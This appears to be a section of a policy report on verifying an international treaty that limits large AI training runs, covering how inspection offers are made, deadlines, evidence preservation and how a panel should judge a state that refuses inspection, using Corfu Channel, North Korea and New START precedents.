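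The offer should be in writing and list every option open to that site, with the passing mark for each and the penalties for failing and for refusing. The host should sign to confirm receipt. Otherwise, a state that refuses can later claim it was never offered the option it would have accepted, and the verifier loses most of what it could have learned from the refusal.

The chemical treaty requires inspectors to consider changes the host suggests at any stage of the inspection. That flexibility suits a factory, where an unexpected piece of equipment may need covering. With a fixed menu, repeated proposals mostly give a violator time, and perhaps a chance to introduce a check it has rehearsed. If none of the listed options suits a site, one counter-proposal at the start should be enough.

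The verifier could also stall by leaving a reasonable proposal unanswered until the host's time ran out and then refusing it. To prevent this, the host's proposal should take effect if the verifier does not answer in time. A careless verifier might then have to accept a weak check, but it can avoid that by keeping someone on duty to answer proposals.

### How long the host may take

The table shows how much of a forbidden three-month (91-day) run would fit inside each of four deadlines. The last column gives the share of a 10^25-operation run that the earlier site, with 10,000 chips working at half their theoretical speed, could complete in the same time.

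| Deadline | Length | Share of a three-month run | Share of a 10^25 run at the 10,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal, from the request for access | 24 days | 26% | 104% |
| MIRI's longer draft, if a state asks for clarification first | 6 days or more | 7% | 26% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, from the inspectors' arrival | 108 hours | 5% | 19% |
| Both MIRI drafts, from the Council's decision to inspect | 24 hours | 1% | 4% |

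The deadlines run from different moments, so the shortest ones look better than they are. The chemical treaty's 108 hours begin only when the team lands. MIRI's 24 hours begin when the Council calls for the inspection, and neither draft limits how long the Council may take to call for it. In the longer draft, a state can first ask its rival to explain itself. The rival must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer within five days, so a request that goes through this stage takes at least six days.

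The last column is more worrying than the one before it because, under the Iran deal's timetable, a host could receive the request, start a forbidden run from scratch and finish it before it had to let anyone in. Faster clusters could finish a run even within the 24-hour deadline. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 chips as powerful as NVIDIA's H100 would reach their proposed limit of 10^24 operations in under three hours, 10,000 chips in a little over a day, and 1,000 chips in about 12 days. No deadline for human visitors can interrupt a three-hour run, so the agreement has to rely on continuous monitoring or slow links to stop it. Deadlines would mainly protect the evidence.

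Shortening every deadline to a few hours would also cause problems. A government needs time to consult its military, its lawyers and the company that owns the building, and a rushed official may refuse because that seems safest. Inspectors also need time to travel. Scher and colleagues suggest placing covered chips within 12 hours' travel of an international airport, which could take up half of their 24-hour deadline. A team would have to be ready to leave at once, and people with the right skills are expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

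A reasonable compromise is 24 hours for the host to make its first reply, 48 hours for its final choice and 96 hours for the check to begin. In 96 hours, the host could complete about 17% of a forbidden run at the example site.

The deadline for finishing the check should depend on the option chosen. Inspectors can count chips in a day. At the illustrative ratio used earlier, a zero-knowledge proof of 100 sampled training steps would occupy the whole cluster for more than five days. A single short deadline would in effect remove the proof from the menu, even though it is the option some honest states mind least.

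### Keeping the evidence while time runs

While the parties wait, the host must leave its records, its chips and the monitoring equipment unchanged. Both MIRI drafts let officials watch the site during the 24 hours and inspect any people or vehicles that leave. This closes a gap left by the chemical treaty, which lets staff leave without being searched.

But data can also leave by cable. An ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits a second could send one terabyte of model weights to another city in about 13 minutes. Guards at the gate are of little use unless something also records the outgoing traffic. The network taps in Cankaya's system would record it if the host had installed them beforehand.

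Cryptographic commitments enforce most of the duty to preserve records, since a host that deletes the records behind the hashes fails the check. Cankaya points out that the verifier would also notice if the host disconnected the taps, because the hashes would stop arriving, so a cheating host would have to make the verifier's own equipment produce convincing false hashes.

Commitments do not cover everything. For example, the host could still wipe the fingerprints of model weights stored on its chips, swap the chips for clean ones or send the engineers abroad. The agreement should specifically forbid these actions from the moment the offer arrives.

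Hosts also need to know when they may delete old records. Cankaya's design has the host store them for "as long as needed", which could mean indefinitely. A fixed period of 12 months would let the verifier ask about work done months earlier while limiting how much a future program could extract from the records. However, a violation that stays hidden for a year would be much harder to prove.

### When the host says that it cannot

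A host may answer that the taps have failed, that its chips cannot run the proof software, or that a court has forbidden entry. Some of these claims will be true, but only the host will know which. A violator can therefore make the same claims to disguise a refusal as an inability to comply.

Gan and Li (2026), in *Screening for Choice Sets*, study this kind of secret. In their model, both sides can judge an option once they see it, but only one side knows which options are feasible. That side can hide a real option but cannot invent one. In most screening models, by contrast, one side hides how much it minds a particular outcome. In one of their examples, a politician wants reforms that only a civil servant knows how to carry out. The politician announces in advance how she will respond to any list of reforms the civil servant brings her.

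If she knew the full list, she could threaten to punish any omission with the worst outcome for him that she can impose without his help. When she doesn't know it, a short list may be honest. Gan and Li show that the rule she announces must then never leave him worse off for revealing more.

Another of their examples, here with illustrative numbers, shows why. A firm wants a regulator to approve its product, and 40% of such products are good. A test that is right 60% of the time gives a favourable result for 48% of products, and such a result is just strong enough to justify approval. A perfect test gives a favourable result for only 40%. If the regulator always used the best test the firm admitted to having, a firm with the perfect test would hide it and offer the weaker one. Under the best rule, the regulator promises the same chance of approval to every firm whose tests meet a minimum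 standard, and uses better tests only to choose the right products to approve.

Gan and Li's point also applies to treaties, which they do not discuss. If the verifier could insist on the strictest check that a host admitted it could carry out, the secretive compliant state in the worked menu would admit only to the proof, because it expects to lose 7 from the proof and 28 from managed access. If the host may instead choose freely among the options it declares, declaring another one never hurts it.

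That rule does not address a violator that claims to have no options. The harsh threat works here when the verifier knows the full list of options, which the parties can establish by testing every option at each site before any dispute. If an option has passed its test and the host later says it is unavailable, the verifier can treat that as a refusal unless the host shows what has changed.

Gan and Li also prove that the politician never does worse when she has more options that don't need the civil servant's help. At a data centre, these would be network taps that are already running, power meters and slow links between groups of chips. They find that the civil servant can end up worse off, so host governments will probably resist installing such equipment. In a reciprocal agreement, though, each government regains as a verifier some of what it loses as a host.

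The theory assumes that any two hosts can be ranked, so that the more capable one can do everything the other can and more. Real sites can't always be ranked this way, because one may accept taps but no foreigners, and another the reverse. The theory also assumes that everyone knows the outcome of each option, but the outcome of an inspection depends on whether the host is guilty.

Each site needs a schedule of options that have passed a joint test there, and the options should not all fail for the same reason. Suppose three options are each out of order 5% of the time. If the faults are unrelated, all three will be down together for about one question in 8,000. If the faults come from taps that all three share, they will be down together 5% of the time, which is more than the 3% of innocent refusals that the earlier example allowed for all causes combined.

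The host should report a breakdown when it happens, because a report made before anyone asks is far more believable than one made afterward. But a violator could break its own taps before starting a training run, so the site can't carry on as normal while the equipment is down. Scher and colleagues would switch off any chips that nobody can verify and move chips out of buildings that nobody can monitor adequately. A milder rule would slow the links between the chips until the repair, so that the site could serve customers but not train a large model.

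Inspectors could start counting chips at once, but Scher and colleagues expect monitoring built into the chips to take two to five years of research, and then perhaps one or two more to update existing chips. Early schedules would therefore have to rely on visits, wiring limits and taps. States with very secret sites might delay joining or keep their AI chips elsewhere.

### The check and a second look

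Once the host has chosen, inspectors should investigate only the question in the offer. Under the chemical treaty, they must not seek or record information clearly unrelated to the concern, or keep any they collect by mistake. The treaty also bars citizens of the accusing and accused states from the team. That rule would be unusual in an agreement between Washington and Beijing, since Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties used the states' own inspectors 95% of the time.

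MIRI's drafts let both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection approve the team. This reassures the host, but a host that could reject names after the request arrived might reject all of them. The parties should agree on a list of inspectors in peacetime and let either side strike out only a few names. Cankaya suggests mixing people of different backgrounds who can watch one another, which makes it harder for one intelligence service to recruit the whole team.

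Some honest hosts will fail, so the agreement should require a second check before it imposes a penalty. But accepting excuses weakens deterrence. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. In the worked menu, the proof catches 70% of violators and the penalty for failing is 100, so a violator expects to lose 70. If it can pass off half of its failures as faults, it expects to lose only 35.

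The second check must therefore use different evidence from the first. If a mismatch appeared in the hashed records, the next step might be to examine the chips or interview the operators. Passing the second check should not cancel the first result. If a violator could try managed access after failing a proof, and passing either one cleared it, it would escape 44% of the time. The host should also have to explain the mismatch, ideally by letting technicians from both sides reproduce the fault.

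While this goes on, the host should slow the links between the suspect chips. If the first check ends by day 11, the example site could have completed a little under half of a forbidden run, and the slower links would stop the rest. With a week for the second check and five days for a decision, the whole procedure could take 23 days. That is almost as long as the Iran deal allowed, but the host could not train a large model during the second half.

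### Who decides

MIRI's longer draft requires a state to grant access, but its articles on inspections, disputes and protective actions contain no rule for a state that refuses. The Council could find that a refusal broke the agreement and call for sanctions or order the state to give up chips. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

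Two neighbouring provisions come close to a rule. A state that withholds data about a declared training run may lose permission for it, and chips must stay off whenever the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. Both attach a consequence to missing information without any accusation, which suits cases where the host may be innocent.

The gap is dangerous because the draft lets any member with "credible evidence" that another is working towards superintelligence take protective action, including, as a last resort, sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. A government that wanted to strike could argue that a refusal was credible evidence, and nothing in the draft would settle the argument. The Council reviews such actions, but it may do so after they have begun.

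It would be better to send the dispute to a panel of three. Each side would name one member, and the parties would draw the third by lot from a list agreed in advance. The panel would decide whether the verifier made a full offer, whether the options were available and what the checks showed. Governments would still make the political decision about how to respond, within the penalties they had already fixed. If the panel could not decide in time, the links would stay slow until it did. A violator could tolerate this for a while, but the slow links would keep it from finishing its run.

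The third member is the weak point. Two rival powers may struggle to find people whom both consider neutral, and each will pressure them. The agreement should not take effect until the list of candidates is complete.

### Requests made to spy

The inspection rules also give a verifier new ways to misbehave. It could ask about a site to learn what the military is doing there, or time a request to disrupt a laboratory just before an important release. Iraq's experience with UN inspections gives governments reason to take these risks seriously.

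The menu itself is the host's best protection, because the host picks the option that reveals least. A verifier that hoped for a tour of the building might get only a yes or no. But even these answers can add up if the verifier controls the wording. If it could choose a different threshold each time it asked about the same eight weeks, it could halve the range of possible sizes with each question and find the size of the largest run to within 1% of the legal threshold in seven questions. The agreement should therefore fix the threshold and forbid a second request about dates that an earlier one has settled.

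Under MIRI's cap of 20 inspections a year, each inspection used for spying leaves one fewer for real suspicions. The cap can also help a violator, because a state that receives its twentieth inspection at the end of September knows that nobody can inspect it again until January, which leaves time for a three-month run. The Council could raise the limit, but in the longer draft that again takes a consensus. Automatically triggered requests should not count towards the cap, so that a violator always risks another inspection.

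A cap for the whole country also does little to protect a single site. Twenty requests a year is about one every 18 days. If each request automatically slowed the links for 20 days, a hostile verifier could keep a rival's best laboratory out of action all year. The limit on links should therefore begin only after a refusal or a failed check, and each site should have its own smaller cap.

The agreement should penalize the verifier only when the panel finds that the verifier invented its evidence or used an inspection for another purpose. If 10% of the questioned states are violating, as in the earlier example, about nine in ten well-founded requests concern innocent hosts. A verifier fined for every request that finds nothing would soon stop making them.

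An agreement should also limit what a check can produce, since this protects the host better than a promise of discretion. Scher and colleagues tell inspectors to pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but they also require the technical body to give both powers everything it receives or generates, including inspection results. Anything the inspectors write down would therefore reach the rival.

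### A sample clause

The clause below was written for this report, and no treaty contains it. Its figures are illustrative. Each site's schedule would list the options the parties have tested there.

1. **Request.** The verifier may ask whether a listed site carried out a training run above the threshold between two stated dates in the past 12 months. It may ask when unexplained chip-hours exceed the agreed figure, or when the neutral official confirms that other evidence concerns that site and those dates. It may not ask again about dates that an earlier request has settled.
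2. **Offer.** The verifier shall send a written offer that lists every option in the site's schedule, the passing mark for each, and the penalties for failing a check and for refusing every option. The choice of one option over another shall carry no penalty.
3. **Preservation.** From receipt of the offer until the request closes, the inspected state shall keep unaltered all records, chips and monitoring equipment that bear on those dates.
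4. **Reply.** Within 24 hours, the inspected state shall choose an option or propose one other that answers the whole question. If the verifier does not answer a proposal within 12 hours, the proposal stands. If the verifier rejects it, the inspected state shall choose from the offer within 48 hours of receiving the offer.
5. **Check.** The check shall begin within 96 hours of the offer and end within the time that the schedule allows for that option. A counter-proposal shall not extend these limits.
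6. **Unavailable options.** An option in the schedule counts as available unless the inspected state reported its failure before the request, or the panel finds that a genuine fault arose later.
7. **Second check.** If the first check finds an anomaly, the inspected state shall complete a second check, based on different evidence, within seven days. Passing it does not cancel the first result. After an anomaly or a refusal, the inspected state shall slow the links between the chips in question until the request closes.
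8. **Referral.** Either side may refer a dispute to the panel, which shall decide the facts within five days. If it reaches no decision, paragraph 7 continues to apply.
9. **Misuse.** No state shall receive more than 20 requests a year, or more than three for one site, apart from those that the agreed chip-hour figure triggers. The verifier shall use the results only to judge compliance with this agreement.

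## Judging a refusal once every option has been offered

Under the sample clause, a state that refuses every option can face the panel of three within days. The panel can easily establish that the state refused. It cannot as easily judge what the refusal implies about the eight weeks at the data centre, because a menu deals only with objections that some option can answer, and governments also refuse for reasons that have little to do with secrets.

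### Innocent reasons that a menu leaves standing

A government that objects on principle can have a sound legal objection and still be at fault. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and 44 men died. Britain announced that it would sweep the channel for more. Albania wanted a joint commission to define the channel first, and warned that sweeping elsewhere in its waters without its consent would violate its sovereignty. British minesweepers went in anyway. The International Court of Justice (1949) ruled unanimously in the Corfu Channel case that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty. It also held Albania responsible for the explosions, because Albania must have known about the mines.

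A state may also refuse inspections to protest over an unrelated dispute. New START, a 2010 treaty, capped the strategic warheads that the United States and Russia could each deploy. Russia stopped allowing inspections, complaining that its own inspectors lacked equal access. The United States replied that they had the visas and flight routes they needed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and set terms for resuming it that no form of managed access could have met. The United States would have to stop supporting Ukraine and bring France and Britain into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

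Distrust of the technology can rule out several options at once. A government that discovers a flaw in the network taps may reject every check that uses their hashes, and if it cannot admit foreigners either, it has no options left. Domestic politics can have the same effect when a coalition partner threatens to resign if inspectors enter the country. The ministers who decide may care more about losing office than about the penalty for refusing, which falls on the state.

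Finally, a government may be too disorganised to answer. The defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the company that owns the building have 48 hours to agree, and they may miss the deadline. Judge Zoričić dissented in the Corfu case partly because Albania had a new government with no experience of international practice, and he thought it difficult to infer anything from how such a government behaved.

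Violators can give all of these reasons too. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes how North Korea kept inspectors out of two sites that the inspectors suspected of holding nuclear waste. Between January and March 1993, North Korea objected that the sites were military, that the agency had used information from a third party, that the United States and South Korea were holding a joint exercise, and that agency officials had joined a hostile plot. The agency offered to discuss arrangements that would ease the security concerns without weakening the inspection, and North Korea still refused. The country tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so the inspectors' suspicion was probably right, but its objections would not have settled the matter in 1993.

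### How far the conclusion can swing

The earlier estimate that a refusing state has a 78% chance of being a violator assumed that 10% of questioned states are violating, that 95% of violators refuse, and that only 3% of compliant states do. If politics and disorder raise the refusal rate among compliant states to 15%, the chance of a violation falls to about 41%. If that refusal rate stays at 3% but only 2% of questioned states are violating, the chance is about 39%. With both changes, it is about 11%.

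| Innocent refusal rate | 2% of questioned states violating | 5% violating | 10% violating | 30% violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| 3% | 39% | 63% | 78% | 93% |
| 5% | 28% | 50% | 68% | 89% |
| 15% | 11% | 25% | 41% | 73% |

The panel can work in odds to separate its two uncertain numbers, the starting chance of a violation and the rate at which compliant states refuse. If compliant states refuse 3% of the time, a violator is about 32 times as likely to refuse as a compliant state, so a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by about 32. If they refuse 15% of the time, it multiplies the odds by about six. Starting odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% chance) become about 3.5 to 1 at the 3% rate and 0.7 to 1 at the 15% rate.

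The unexplained chip-hours that prompted the request are already part of the starting odds, so the panel must not count them again as confirmation. A second refusal on the same grounds adds almost no evidence, because a compliant state that refused once on principle will do so again. Multiplying the odds by 32 for each refusal would make a stubborn but compliant state look guilty.

### Estimating the innocent refusal rate

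The parties could run trial inspections at sites that both sides believe are compliant and count the refusals. To show with 95% confidence that the refusal rate is below 3%, they would need about 100 trials in a row without a refusal, which would take five years at 20 trials a year. Thirty trials without a refusal are still consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. Governments also agree to trials in calm periods, when they have little reason to refuse, so even 100 trials would probably underestimate the refusal rate.

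Each government could also register its objections in advance, listing for every site the options it could not accept and why. If a government objects to every option at a site, the parties learn before any dispute begins that they need another option there. The share of such sites gives a rough minimum for the rate at which innocent governments would refuse. But governments will leave out their most sensitive reasons. Iraq, for example, would have been very unlikely to explain in writing that inspectors might expose the people who guarded Saddam Hussein. A violator could also register objections it does not really hold.

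Real disputes would teach the parties little, because they would seldom learn which of the refusing states had been innocent.

Refusals also come in clusters. Russia's decision covered every inspection under New START, whatever the Americans wanted to see. Suppose a government is in a quarrel of this kind one-tenth of the time and refuses everything while it lasts. That adds about ten percentage points to its average innocent refusal rate, but the average is wrong for both calm periods and quarrels. A refusal in a calm period is strong evidence of a violation, but the panel learns nothing from a refusal during a quarrel, when compliant states and violators alike refuse.

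The circumstances of a refusal may be more useful than any average across refusals. A state that refuses inspectors at every site looks more like it is protesting than one that refuses them at a single site and admits them elsewhere. An objection on file since the agreement began is more believable than one that first appears after a request to inspect.

Waiting can also help distinguish some innocent refusers from violators. A disorganized government may be ready to choose an option within a week, whereas a violator still expects to fail the check. The panel could therefore accept a late choice at any time during its five days. If two-thirds of the innocent refusers then chose an option and no violators did, the innocent refusal rate would fall from 15% to 5%, and the chance that a state still refusing was a violator would rise from 41% to 68%.

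### Two separate findings

If the verifier made a complete offer, the options worked and the state chose none of them, the refusal proves without any statistics that the state broke its duty to answer. The panel has to infer separately whether the state also carried out a prohibited training run.

In 1993, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that North Korea was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because the country had denied access. In a separate paragraph, the Board found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had gone into weapons. It did not find that any had, even though, besides the refusal, it had evidence that samples of plutonium and waste did not fit North Korea's account of having reprocessed fuel only once.

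The American government went further in separating the two questions over New START. In its January 2023 report to Congress, it said it could not certify that Russia was complying with the treaty, and the Arms Control Association gives the refused inspections as a main reason. Yet it also judged that Russia had probably stayed below the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads at the end of 2022, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It could make that judgment because it had other ways of monitoring Russian forces. A verifier may have far less other evidence about a data centre.

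### What a court would infer

The Corfu Channel judgment is useful because one state had exclusive control of the evidence, as happens with a closed data centre. Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance, and produced a witness who said he had seen mines loaded onto two of the ships. The International Court of Justice held that such a serious charge required more certainty than this evidence provided.

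The Court then asked whether Albania had at least known. It said that a state does not necessarily know everything that happens on its territory, and that control of the territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. But because that control often keeps a victim from obtaining direct proof, the victim should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". These inferences must leave no room for reasonable doubt, and they carry special weight when several linked facts lead to a single conclusion.

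In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, inferring from the facts that it must have known about the mines. Albania watched the strait closely and had fired towards passing ships. Laying the mines would have taken more than two hours, with the minelayers within about 500 metres of the coast. When the Court's experts sent a blacked-out boat past an Albanian look-out post on a moonless night, observers on shore saw and heard it. After the mines were discovered, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry.

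Britain also refused to hand over naval orders that the Court had requested, pleading naval secrecy. The orders might have shown whether the warships were sent to spy on Albania's defences. The Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves supported. It did count Albania's silence against Albania, because other evidence pointed the same way.

A panel following this approach could not find from a refusal alone that a run took place, because even a 91% chance leaves room for reasonable doubt. A state that signed up to a menu has less excuse for pleading secrecy than Britain had, since the menu exists to protect its secrets. The parties are free to write a stricter rule, but they would then convict some innocent states.

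Independent evidence can substantially change the estimated chance of a violation. Suppose a whistleblower's account is ten times as likely to appear if there was a violation as if there was not. If innocent parties refuse 3% of the time, the account raises the chance of a violation from 78% to 97%. If they refuse 15% of the time, it raises the chance from 41% to 88%. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also suggests testing a laboratory's models for gains in ability that its declared work cannot explain.

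### Matching the penalty to the finding

There is a good case for penalising a refusing state only for the refusal, since an innocent state is then punished only for something it did. The objection is that a rich violator will accept the penalty whenever the violation is worth more. If the penalty for refusing is 40 and a secret model is worth 60, the government gains 20 by training the model and refusing the check.

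Presuming guilt does not solve this. In the worked model with the full menu, a violator expects to lose 75 by attempting the proof. Suppose a violator loses 40 by refusing, and another 60 if the panel infers a prohibited run from the refusal. If the panel infers this for 60% of the violators that refuse, a violator expects to lose 76 by refusing. Violators would then rather attempt the proof, and about 30% of them would pass.

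Requiring independent evidence for the extra 60 avoids the problem, as long as a state that has passed a check can also be convicted on such evidence. Even if the evidence were certain to emerge, a violator would still refuse, because it would lose 100 by refusing and 105 by taking the proof.

| Finding | What the panel needs | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The state broke its duty to answer | A complete offer, a signed receipt, working options and no acceptance | Slower links between the chips, extra monitoring, then loss of an agreed trade benefit, until the state completes a check |
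| The state carried out a prohibited run | Independent facts that leave no other reasonable explanation | The full penalty for a failed check, surrender of chips and sanctions |

The chemical weapons treaty has a comparable series of escalating responses. As Trapp explains, its Executive Council can ask a state to fix a problem by a set date. If the state does not, the conference of all member states can restrict its rights until it does, and can recommend collective measures where the damage is serious. The most serious cases can go to the United Nations. Referral there would achieve little here, because the United States and China can each veto Security Council action.

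Daley proposes more intrusive inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access as intermediate steps. Both suit a refusal because the verifier can reverse them when the host cooperates. They can also become more severe the longer the refusal lasts, since most refusals caused by quarrels or administrative confusion eventually end. The total penalty, including the loss from slower links, has to stay below 75, or violators will choose the proof instead of refusing.

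A refusal does not entitle the verifier to collect the evidence itself. Britain defended its minesweeping off Albania as a way to secure the mines before anyone removed them. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument, noting that only the most powerful states could use such a right. It did, however, treat Albania's failure to investigate as an extenuating circumstance for Britain. A government that broke into its rival's data centre after a refusal could expect a similar answer.

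### What a refusal cannot show

Even a panel that was certain a run had taken place could not learn its size from the refusal. The chip count sets an upper limit, since the 10,000 chips at the example site, at half their theoretical speed, could have completed at most about 2.4 × 10^25 operations in eight weeks, or 2.4 times the threshold. But a refusal is as consistent with a run just over the threshold as with one at that limit. It also does not show what the model can do or whether a copy has left the building.

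It also provides no evidence about unknown sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 NVIDIA H100-equivalent chips, but are unsure about sites with 1,000. A hidden site with 1,000 chips like those in the running example would need nearly eight months to reach 10^25 operations. Meanwhile, its owner could accept and pass every check at its declared sites.

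Research that needs few chips is even harder to monitor. Scher cites an analysis of the new training methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small, though some ideas work only at large scale and need bigger, more visible tests. An agreement that limits only training runs would still allow this research.

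### From request to finding

Suppose the host's reports account for 4 million of the 13.4 million chip-hours available at the site during the eight weeks. The remaining 9.4 million far exceed the agreed trigger of 1.5 million and could support a run of 1.7 × 10^25 operations. The secretariat sends its written offer, which lists full access, managed access and the supervised record check. The penalty is 100 for failing and 40 for refusing. The host signs the receipt and must now preserve its records.

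After 20 hours, the host proposes that its own national auditor certify the site. The secretariat rejects this ten hours later, because the auditor works for the government under suspicion. At hour 47, the foreign ministry declines all three options. It says it is protesting the chip export controls that the rival state announced that month. The host slows the links between the chips, as the clause requires, and the secretariat refers the case to the panel.

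The panel first checks the offer. In this case the offer was complete, all three options had passed a joint test at the site in the spring, and the host had reported no fault since. The host therefore broke its duty to answer by refusing.

The panel then considers the protest. The export controls are real, and if they had led the host to refuse every request, its refusal would be very weak evidence of a violation. But the host accepted a record check at another site a week after the controls began. The panel judges that an innocent state in this position would refuse perhaps 5% of the time, which puts the chance of a violation at about 68%. On day seven the panel reports that the host broke its duty to answer, and that nobody has established that a prohibited run took place.

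The links stay slow, and a month later the host loses an agreed trade benefit. The host could end both measures by completing a record check, but it does not.

On day 50, an engineer from the site gives the secretariat a copy of network traffic from week eight that the host had stored. The copy matches a hash that the taps recorded at the time. It contains part of a saved model and a training log totaling 1.6 × 10^25 operations. At half of theoretical speed, a run of that size would take 8.9 million chip-hours, which fits within the 9.4 million that the host never explained.

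The host replies that the engineer forged the log. But the hash fixed the log's contents in week eight, before the secretariat asked any questions, so anyone forging it would have had to do so while the chips were still running. The host offers no other explanation for the missing hours. The panel finds by two votes to one, with the host's member dissenting, that the site carried out a prohibited training run.
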